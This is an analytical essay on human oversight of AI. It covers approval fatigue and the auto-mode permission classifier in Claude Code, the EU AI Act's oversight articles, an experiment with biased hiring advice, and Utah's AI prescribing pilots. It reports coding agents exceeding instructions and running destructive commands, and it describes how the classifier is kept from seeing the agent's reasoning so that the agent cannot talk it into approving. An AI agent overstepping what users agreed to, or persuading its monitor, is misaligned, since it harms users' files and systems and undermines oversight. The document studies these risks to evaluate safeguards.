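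Turn length is one possible explanation. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions and found that a typical prompt from a novice at the task led to about five actions by the agent, compared with 12 for an expert. If people had the same small chance of interrupting at each action, and interrupted 5% of five-action turns, they would interrupt almost 12% of 12-action turns. This is only an illustration, because expertise at a task isn't the same as experience with Claude Code, but it shows that interruptions per turn can more than double without anyone watching more closely.

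Experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more correction, as Anthropic concedes in a footnote. Its follow-up found that the share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19% between October 2025 and April 2026, while the estimated value of the average session rose by 27%. Those figures cover all users, so they don't show whether individuals moved to harder tasks as they gained experience.

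The people at 750 sessions were also unusually heavy users. The data covered only accounts opened after September 19, 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by the study's publication had averaged about five a day. They may have been more willing to trust the agent from the start. Claude Code also required manual approval by default at the time, so some of the rise in automatic approval may come from people gradually discovering a setting that would have suited them from the beginning. Following the same people over time would help separate these explanations.

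Complacency is a more worrying possibility. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers about how much independence they gave their agents and how closely they reviewed requests. Developers who gave more independence reported more approvals without close review in 48 of 77 comparisons, and the researchers found no sign that they compensated with other safeguards. Even among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 34% of respondents said they had become less careful about permission requests over time, and 42% said they sometimes skipped the agent's displayed reasoning or stopped reading it partway.

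These answers don't rule out monitoring, because someone can skim the requests and still notice when the work goes off course. Baumann and colleagues found that users pushed back after about 46% of prompts, by correcting the agent, rejecting its work or reporting a failure. They did so about as often when the agent had written nearly all the code. A language model labelled these responses, so the percentage is approximate, but it suggests that users express only a small part of their disagreement by interrupting the agent.

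Monitoring, unlike approval, may catch a destructive command too late. The developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues most often intervened because the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), and only 34% named a risky or destructive command as a reason. A person watching has time to notice an agent rewriting the wrong part of a program, but a command that deletes a database may finish before she can stop it.

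Nobody has published the share of interruptions that were justified, so we can't tell whether the rise from 5% to 9% reflects better supervision. A falling rate is just as ambiguous. Among Anthropic's staff, interventions per session dropped from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while success on their hardest tasks doubled. The agent probably needed less correction, but complacent users would also have intervened less.

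### Approval fatigue

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users approved 93% of permission requests. By August 2026 the figure was 97%, according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026). The company attributes this partly to approval fatigue, in which people stop paying attention to what they approve. As with alert fatigue in hospitals, the rate alone isn't proof of fatigue, because most requests are for routine commands that deserve approval.

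Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented before starting work, so they weren't approving everything by habit. Some of these rejections were probably requests for changes, but a plan is also easier to judge than a command, because the user can compare it with what she wanted. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), which analyses 290 reports of agents damaging files, gives the example of a request to run a setup script. The request looks routine, but approving it allows any code in the script to run.

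Anthropic then commissioned a test with seeded errors. A research company had 1,053 paid testers use Claude Code in a practice environment, and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew that they were taking part in a study, but not what it measured. Afterwards, the researchers compared their responses with those of auto mode, a feature in which software reviews the agent's actions:

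| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and auto mode caught 89%. Having a person check the commands auto mode allowed would have added little, because the testers caught only 6 of the 116 dangerous commands it missed.

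The testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests, which is consistent with fatigue. Even early on, though, they approved about five in six, so fatigue can't be the main reason they missed so many. Some may not have understood the commands, and others may have been careless because none of their own files were at risk.

People did much better in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026). Participants supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which overstepped what it should have done. Those who approved each action individually rejected about 60% of the overreaching ones. As in the Army's convoy experiments, frequent errors may have kept people alert. Writing rules in advance didn't help, and in the initial sample, people who wrote them blocked 25 percentage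 points less overreach than those who approved each action.

### Moving approvals to software

Anthropic built auto mode because many users were already avoiding permission requests. By June 2026, a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off, and almost half of active users of the command-line version had created rules that let the agent run practically any command without asking.

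In auto mode, routine actions such as reading files go ahead without review. A language model, which Anthropic calls a classifier, checks riskier actions against the user's instructions and a list of prohibited types of action. A quick first check flags anything suspicious, and a slower second check decides whether to block it. If the action is blocked, the agent looks for a safer method. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the software goes back to asking the user for permission.

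The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's reasons for them. Anthropic removed the reasons so that the agent could not talk the classifier into approving something dangerous. When engineers tried including the agent's messages and the results of its actions, the classifier became worse at catching actions that went too far. Anthropic thus gives the classifier less explanation than it gives human users.

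On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff, the first version of the classifier blocked only 0.4% of harmless ones. But it missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had exceeded its instructions. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, a user who asks the agent to "clean up" proposed changes to some code hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

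In its original account, Anthropic wrote that auto mode was "arguably a regression" for anyone who carefully reviews every action. The August test suggests that few people review that carefully, at least in a practice environment. Auto mode also did better in a comparison of real sessions. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and may have used manual approval for riskier work.

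Anthropic has a commercial interest in these results because it sells Claude Code. It promotes auto mode partly by reporting that business customers who adopt it complete about 25% more code changes. The company also ran or commissioned all the tests that favour auto mode over human approval. The software developer Simon Willison accepts that asking people to approve constant requests doesn't keep them safe. But in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) also points to the 11% of dangerous commands that auto mode missed, and asks for more independent confirmation of its defences against malicious instructions hidden in files and web pages.

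The new default also makes the February figures harder to compare with later ones. By November 12, 2026, interactive sessions started in auto mode on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Someone who no longer approves each action may have just kept the default, so later rises in automatic approval will be weaker evidence of users' trust.

Most of this evidence comes from programming, where people can often test the result and restore an earlier version. In Anthropic's wider sample of agents' actions, which included other kinds of work, only 0.8% seemed irreversible. Anthropic argues that regulators should not require people to approve every action, because this would create friction without necessarily making agents safer. It still recommends that users review the agent's actions when it makes high-stakes changes to live systems. *Running auto mode in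 production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who uses auto mode for most of his work but checks each action by hand when the agent has access to systems that customers depend on.

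## The EU's human-oversight rule and Utah's prescribing pilots

The European Union's AI Act requires companies to build "high-risk" AI systems so that people can oversee them in use. These include many systems used in hiring, lending and criminal justice, and AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The Act does not generally require people to approve each action a system takes, a kind of requirement Anthropic argued against. Utah has taken another approach in its trials of AI prescribing, where doctors check every prescription at first and only a sample later.

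### What the Act requires

The Act divides responsibility between the provider, which develops a system, and the deployer, which uses it. Four of its articles bear on what operators see and what they may do:

| Article | Requirement | What it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | The provider tells the deployer how accurate the system is, where its limits lie and how to interpret its output | Displays and instructions |
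| 14 | Operators can understand the system's limits, interpret its output and stay aware of automation bias | Displays and training |
| 14 | Operators can disregard, override or reverse an output, or stop the system | Authority to refuse |
| 26 | The deployer gives the job to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support | Training and authority to refuse |
| 86 | The deployer explains the system's role, and the main elements of the decision, to a person it significantly affects | Explanations for the affected person |

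An explanation under Article 86 comes too late to help the operator decide. It could still expose an error, for example if a rejected borrower learns that the bank counted a debt she had already repaid.

Article 14, reproduced in full in the European Commission's *Article 14*, covers what operators are able to do. They must be "enabled, as appropriate and proportionate" to understand the system and to interpret and override its output. A bank could provide clear screens, good training and a working stop button, and its staff could still miss most of the system's mistakes. The article requires that people be able to oversee the system "effectively", but it sets no target veto or escalation rate and no minimum share of errors that operators must catch.

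Leaving out a target veto rate was sensible, because good and bad operators can veto recommendations at the same rate. Requiring operators to catch a minimum share of deliberately planted errors would be a more meaningful standard, though regulators would have to set that minimum separately for each kind of system.

Article 14 is also one-sided, because it asks operators to remain aware of their tendency to over-rely on a system but doesn't mention the opposite tendency to reject good recommendations. It is strictest about remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, although the EU or a member state can waive this for police and border authorities if it considers the requirement disproportionate.

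*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that human oversight under Article 14 is aimed particularly at risks that remain after a provider has met the Act's other requirements, including those on data, accuracy and cybersecurity.

The duties in Articles 13, 14 and 26 do not apply yet. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed them to December 2, 2027 for systems the Act classifies by their use, such as hiring software, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. The National Law Review gives both dates in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

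### Recruiters and bankers with a biased adviser

Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether human oversight prevents discrimination. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* describes their experiment, run in the summer of 2023 with 1,411 recruitment and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each participant chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs to hire or lend to.

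The applicants were real people who had earlier added up numbers for five minutes and decided how much of a small loan to pay back. The recruiters' pay depended on how many sums their chosen applicant had got right, and the bankers' pay depended on how much theirs had repaid.

About a third of the professionals chose alone. Another third had advice from "fair" software that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest had advice from "generic" software that used both. The generic software strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

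This bias was easy to see because the screen graded every characteristic of each applicant. A participant with the generic software might see "Male + +" in one column and "Female − −" in the other. The researchers also warned these participants that relying on the software could lead them to discriminate. Few workplaces are likely to tell operators so plainly what is wrong with a system.

The participants followed the generic software as often as the fair software, but followed neither very often. Even when the software graded one applicant two steps above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the advice.

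The advice still influenced them. Professionals who chose alone tended to favour women. This preference disappeared with the fair software and became a preference for men with the generic software. The fair software did not reduce bias based on nationality.

EU Policy Lab (2025), summarising the study for the Commission, concludes that human oversight alone can't prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it. The experiment supports the first claim. The second depends on what oversight is compared with. No group in the experiment let the software decide alone, but participants followed the generic software only a little more often than chance, so they probably discriminated less than it would have alone. However, they overrode biased advice no more often than fair advice, which weakened the effect of the fair software just as much. They therefore showed no sign of telling good recommendations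 from bad, which oversight depends on.

Participants also had a financial reason to accept biased advice. The generic models predicted applicants' results with about 91% accuracy and the fair ones with about 85%, though the researchers had no separate set of applicants to confirm these figures. A recruiter who ignored the generic software for the sake of fairness could expect to earn less, so the experiment tested whether people would give up earnings to avoid discriminating as well as whether they noticed the bias.

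In later interviews and workshops, thirteen of the professionals described their role as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. They also wanted more guidance on when to override a system and feedback on whether their decisions had been correct. Article 14 ensures that they can override a system, but it contains no guidance on when they should.

### Permission to adjust a forecast

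In *Putting a Human in the Loop* (Oxford Law Blogs), Daniela Sele and Marina Chugunova describe a smaller experiment on what happens when people are allowed to change a recommendation. It took place in 2021 with 292 students at ETH, a technical university in Zurich, who used short profiles to predict how well other people had done in a mathematics test. The students could take advice from a statistical model or from another person. The two sources gave almost identical estimates, and the students knew that both were equally accurate on average.

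Students chose the model 66% of the time when they had to accept its advice unchanged. When they could adjust the advice, they chose the model 7 percentage points more often and felt more confident in their predictions. But their adjustments made the final estimates less accurate. They adjusted estimates that were far off less often than those that were nearly right, and tended to change them by less.

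Letting students overrule the model thus made it more popular but did not improve the results. An organisation might still accept this to get reluctant staff to use a good model, but a regulator who wants people to catch serious errors should not, because these students corrected the model least when its errors were most serious.

Participants in both experiments had little information they could use to correct the software. Gaudeul and colleagues deliberately limited their software to facts that participants could also see, and the students had only a short profile. By contrast, the Allegheny County screeners and the Army's convoy operators had information that their software lacked. Article 14 concentrates on the operator's understanding of the system. It doesn't cover whether she has independent evidence about the case, which may matter more.

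### Whether oversight rules do harm

Ben Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, argues that rules of this kind can be worse than useless. He surveyed 41 policies and concluded from earlier experiments that people can't provide the oversight that most of the policies expect. On his account, the policies also make faulty tools look acceptable. A government agency can answer criticism of a risk score by saying that an official makes the final decision, even if the official rarely notices when the score is wrong. If something goes wrong, the agency and the software company can blame the official.

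Green would require agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, and to show evidence that their proposed oversight works, before the public reviews the plan. A specialist quoted in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* is similarly concerned that too many people treat oversight as a "panacea" and stop worrying about the AI.

The usual reply is that oversight also serves purposes other than catching errors. Sele and Chugunova list accountability and legal safeguards alongside quality control. If a bank's software rejects a loan because it matched the applicant to another person with the same name, the applicant needs someone who can listen and reverse the decision. That person is useful even if they would never have found the mistake alone, because the applicant supplies the missing fact.

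This is a good argument for giving people the power to overrule a system, but it doesn't answer Green's main objection. An appeal helps only those who know something is wrong and have the time to complain. The possibility of appeal gives no reason to believe that an official who reviews hundreds of scores a week will find the other errors, and it is unfair to hold her responsible for errors she had no realistic way of finding. A right to overrule and the evidence Green demands would work better together. The word "effectively" is the closest the Act comes to his demand, so a lot depends on what proof regulators accept.

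### Utah's staged reviews

Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can suspend some state rules for a company that wants to test an AI service. Two of its pilots use human review as a temporary test of the system. In the first, software from Doctronic renews prescriptions for about 190 common drugs. In the second, which began in October 2026, software from Nolla Health issues new prescriptions for acne from a short list of skin treatments.

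| | Renewals (Doctronic) | Acne (Nolla Health) |
|---|---|---|
| A physician approves each prescription first | First 250 patients | First 100 patients |
| A physician reviews each decision afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Up to the 500th patient |
| Physicians check a sample | 5% to 10% of renewals each month | Weekly |

The acne stages come from Bruce's *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026). The renewal stages come from the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which both sides signed in October 2025 even though it is titled a draft. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that Doctronic will check only 10% of cases, so the company may have changed the second renewal stage since signing.

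The renewal software confirms the patient's identity, looks up the prescription and asks about side effects, other drugs and recent changes in health. It must pass the case to a physician if the answers conflict or the case is too complex. Patients can ask for a physician at any point. The software labels its renewals so that pharmacists can recognise them and send doubtful ones back.

Unlike the EU's rule, the contract requires figures. Every month Doctronic must report how many requests its software accepted and denied, how many of each a physician reviewed, and how often the physician agreed. From the second stage it must also track how often patients and pharmacists escalate. But the contract doesn't set a threshold for any of these rates, and the pilot moves from one stage to the next based on the number of patients. The state can end the agreement at any time, including over a bad result,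 but it hasn't committed to a definition of a bad result.

### What the renewal figures show

Doctronic's results for the first five months appeared in May 2026. Here they are, scaled to 1,000 requests:

| What the software did | What the physician thought | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended renewal | Agreed | 655 |
| Recommended renewal | Wanted more information | 65 |
| Escalated the case | Agreed | 193 |
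| Escalated the case | Considered it too cautious | 87 |

The software's escalation rate was therefore 28%, and physicians disagreed with it in about 15% of all cases. The actual number of requests was probably much smaller than 1,000, since this stage covers only 250 patients. TechTarget reports that the software escalated cases because of complications or a need for new laboratory tests, and that physicians who wanted more information were often looking for test results too.

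Doctronic also published a higher agreement rate, 97% instead of 91%, by counting recommended renewals that satisfied at least one of two physicians. The second physician reviewed only the cases in which the first wanted more information, not the 655 the first had approved, so the second review could only raise the rate. Second physicians disagreed with most of the requests for more information, so they might well have questioned some of the approvals.

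Even the 91% measures agreement rather than accuracy. The physicians worked for the company and judged each renewal from information the software had gathered, so they might have had no way to tell if it had failed to ask about a new symptom. They could also see its recommendation when they judged. The state has started an independent review, which could address some of these problems, particularly if the reviewers contact patients or decide before they see the recommendation.

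In an earlier update, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents. The company had rated the medical risk of each disagreement, and no rating was higher than "minor-to-moderate". These ratings are more useful than the agreement rate alone, because that rate gives equal weight to a physician asking for a routine blood test and one spotting a dangerous drug combination.

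Adam Oskowitz, a founder of Doctronic, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could tune the software to approve more renewals, since physicians thought 31% of its escalations too cautious. That may be a mistake. If a wrong renewal is as bad as five reviews, the software should escalate any case it has less than an 80% chance of getting right. Physicians thought the other 69% did need their review, so the typical escalated case was far below that threshold. An appropriate escalation doesn't always prevent an error, but on these numbers the software could just as easily be escalating too few cases. Before approving more renewals, Doctronic would have to identify a group of cases in which physicians almost never add anything.

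The only such figure for the acne pilot comes from Nolla Health. According to a news summary that the forum user Responsibility2nd (2026) reposted as *Utah Clears World's First Autonomous (Acne) Prescriptions without Doctors*, the company says clinicians agree with its recommendations more than 96% of the time. The figure appeared the day after the launch, so it can't describe the pilot's patients. The summary adds that the software must hand over any case in which it can't "confidently select a treatment".

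### From every prescription to a sample

Reviewing the first 100 patients can reveal a common fault but not a rare one. If physicians found no wrong prescriptions among them, the true error rate could still be as high as 3% (at 95% confidence). After 500 patients without a detected error, that upper limit would drop to 0.6%. These limits assume that physicians catch every error. If they catch only half, the limits double to about 6% and 1.2%. The state could measure how many errors physicians catch by planting known errors among the cases they review. This would also show whether they keep paying attention after approving dozens of good prescriptions.

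Once reviewers check only 5% to 10% of renewals, a wrong renewal has at least a 90% chance of never reaching them unless the patient or a pharmacist reports it. The sample can still show whether the error rate is rising, but review no longer protects most patients individually. That might be reasonable for an acne cream, but the renewal list includes blood thinners and a drug for irregular heartbeat, where a single mistake can be serious.

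*Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) calls the first pilot's safeguards "meaningful" and the programme a measured step. Public Citizen, a consumer group, objects in its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) that human review becomes "episodic rather than continuous". In April 2026 the state's medical licensing board asked for the renewal pilot's immediate suspension. The Utah Department of Commerce pointed out in its *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026) that a physician was still reviewing every refill. That was a fair answer for the first stage, but it will no longer apply once the pilot moves past that stage.

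Utah also approved a third pilot that April, for psychiatric drugs. PYMNTS's *States Move to License AI Doctors as the FDA Steps Back* reports that the pilot accepts only stable patients who already have a treatment plan from a psychiatrist. This restriction reduces the risk without relying on anyone's vigilance.

The contracts also address part of Green's complaint about blame. In the acne pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) forbids the company to disclaim liability to users for physical, medical or legal harm from the software's outputs. Under the renewal contract, the state's licensing division will not take action against a physician for relying on the software if she only lent her name to a prescription it issued and had no direct contact with the patient. Injured patients can still sue the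 company.
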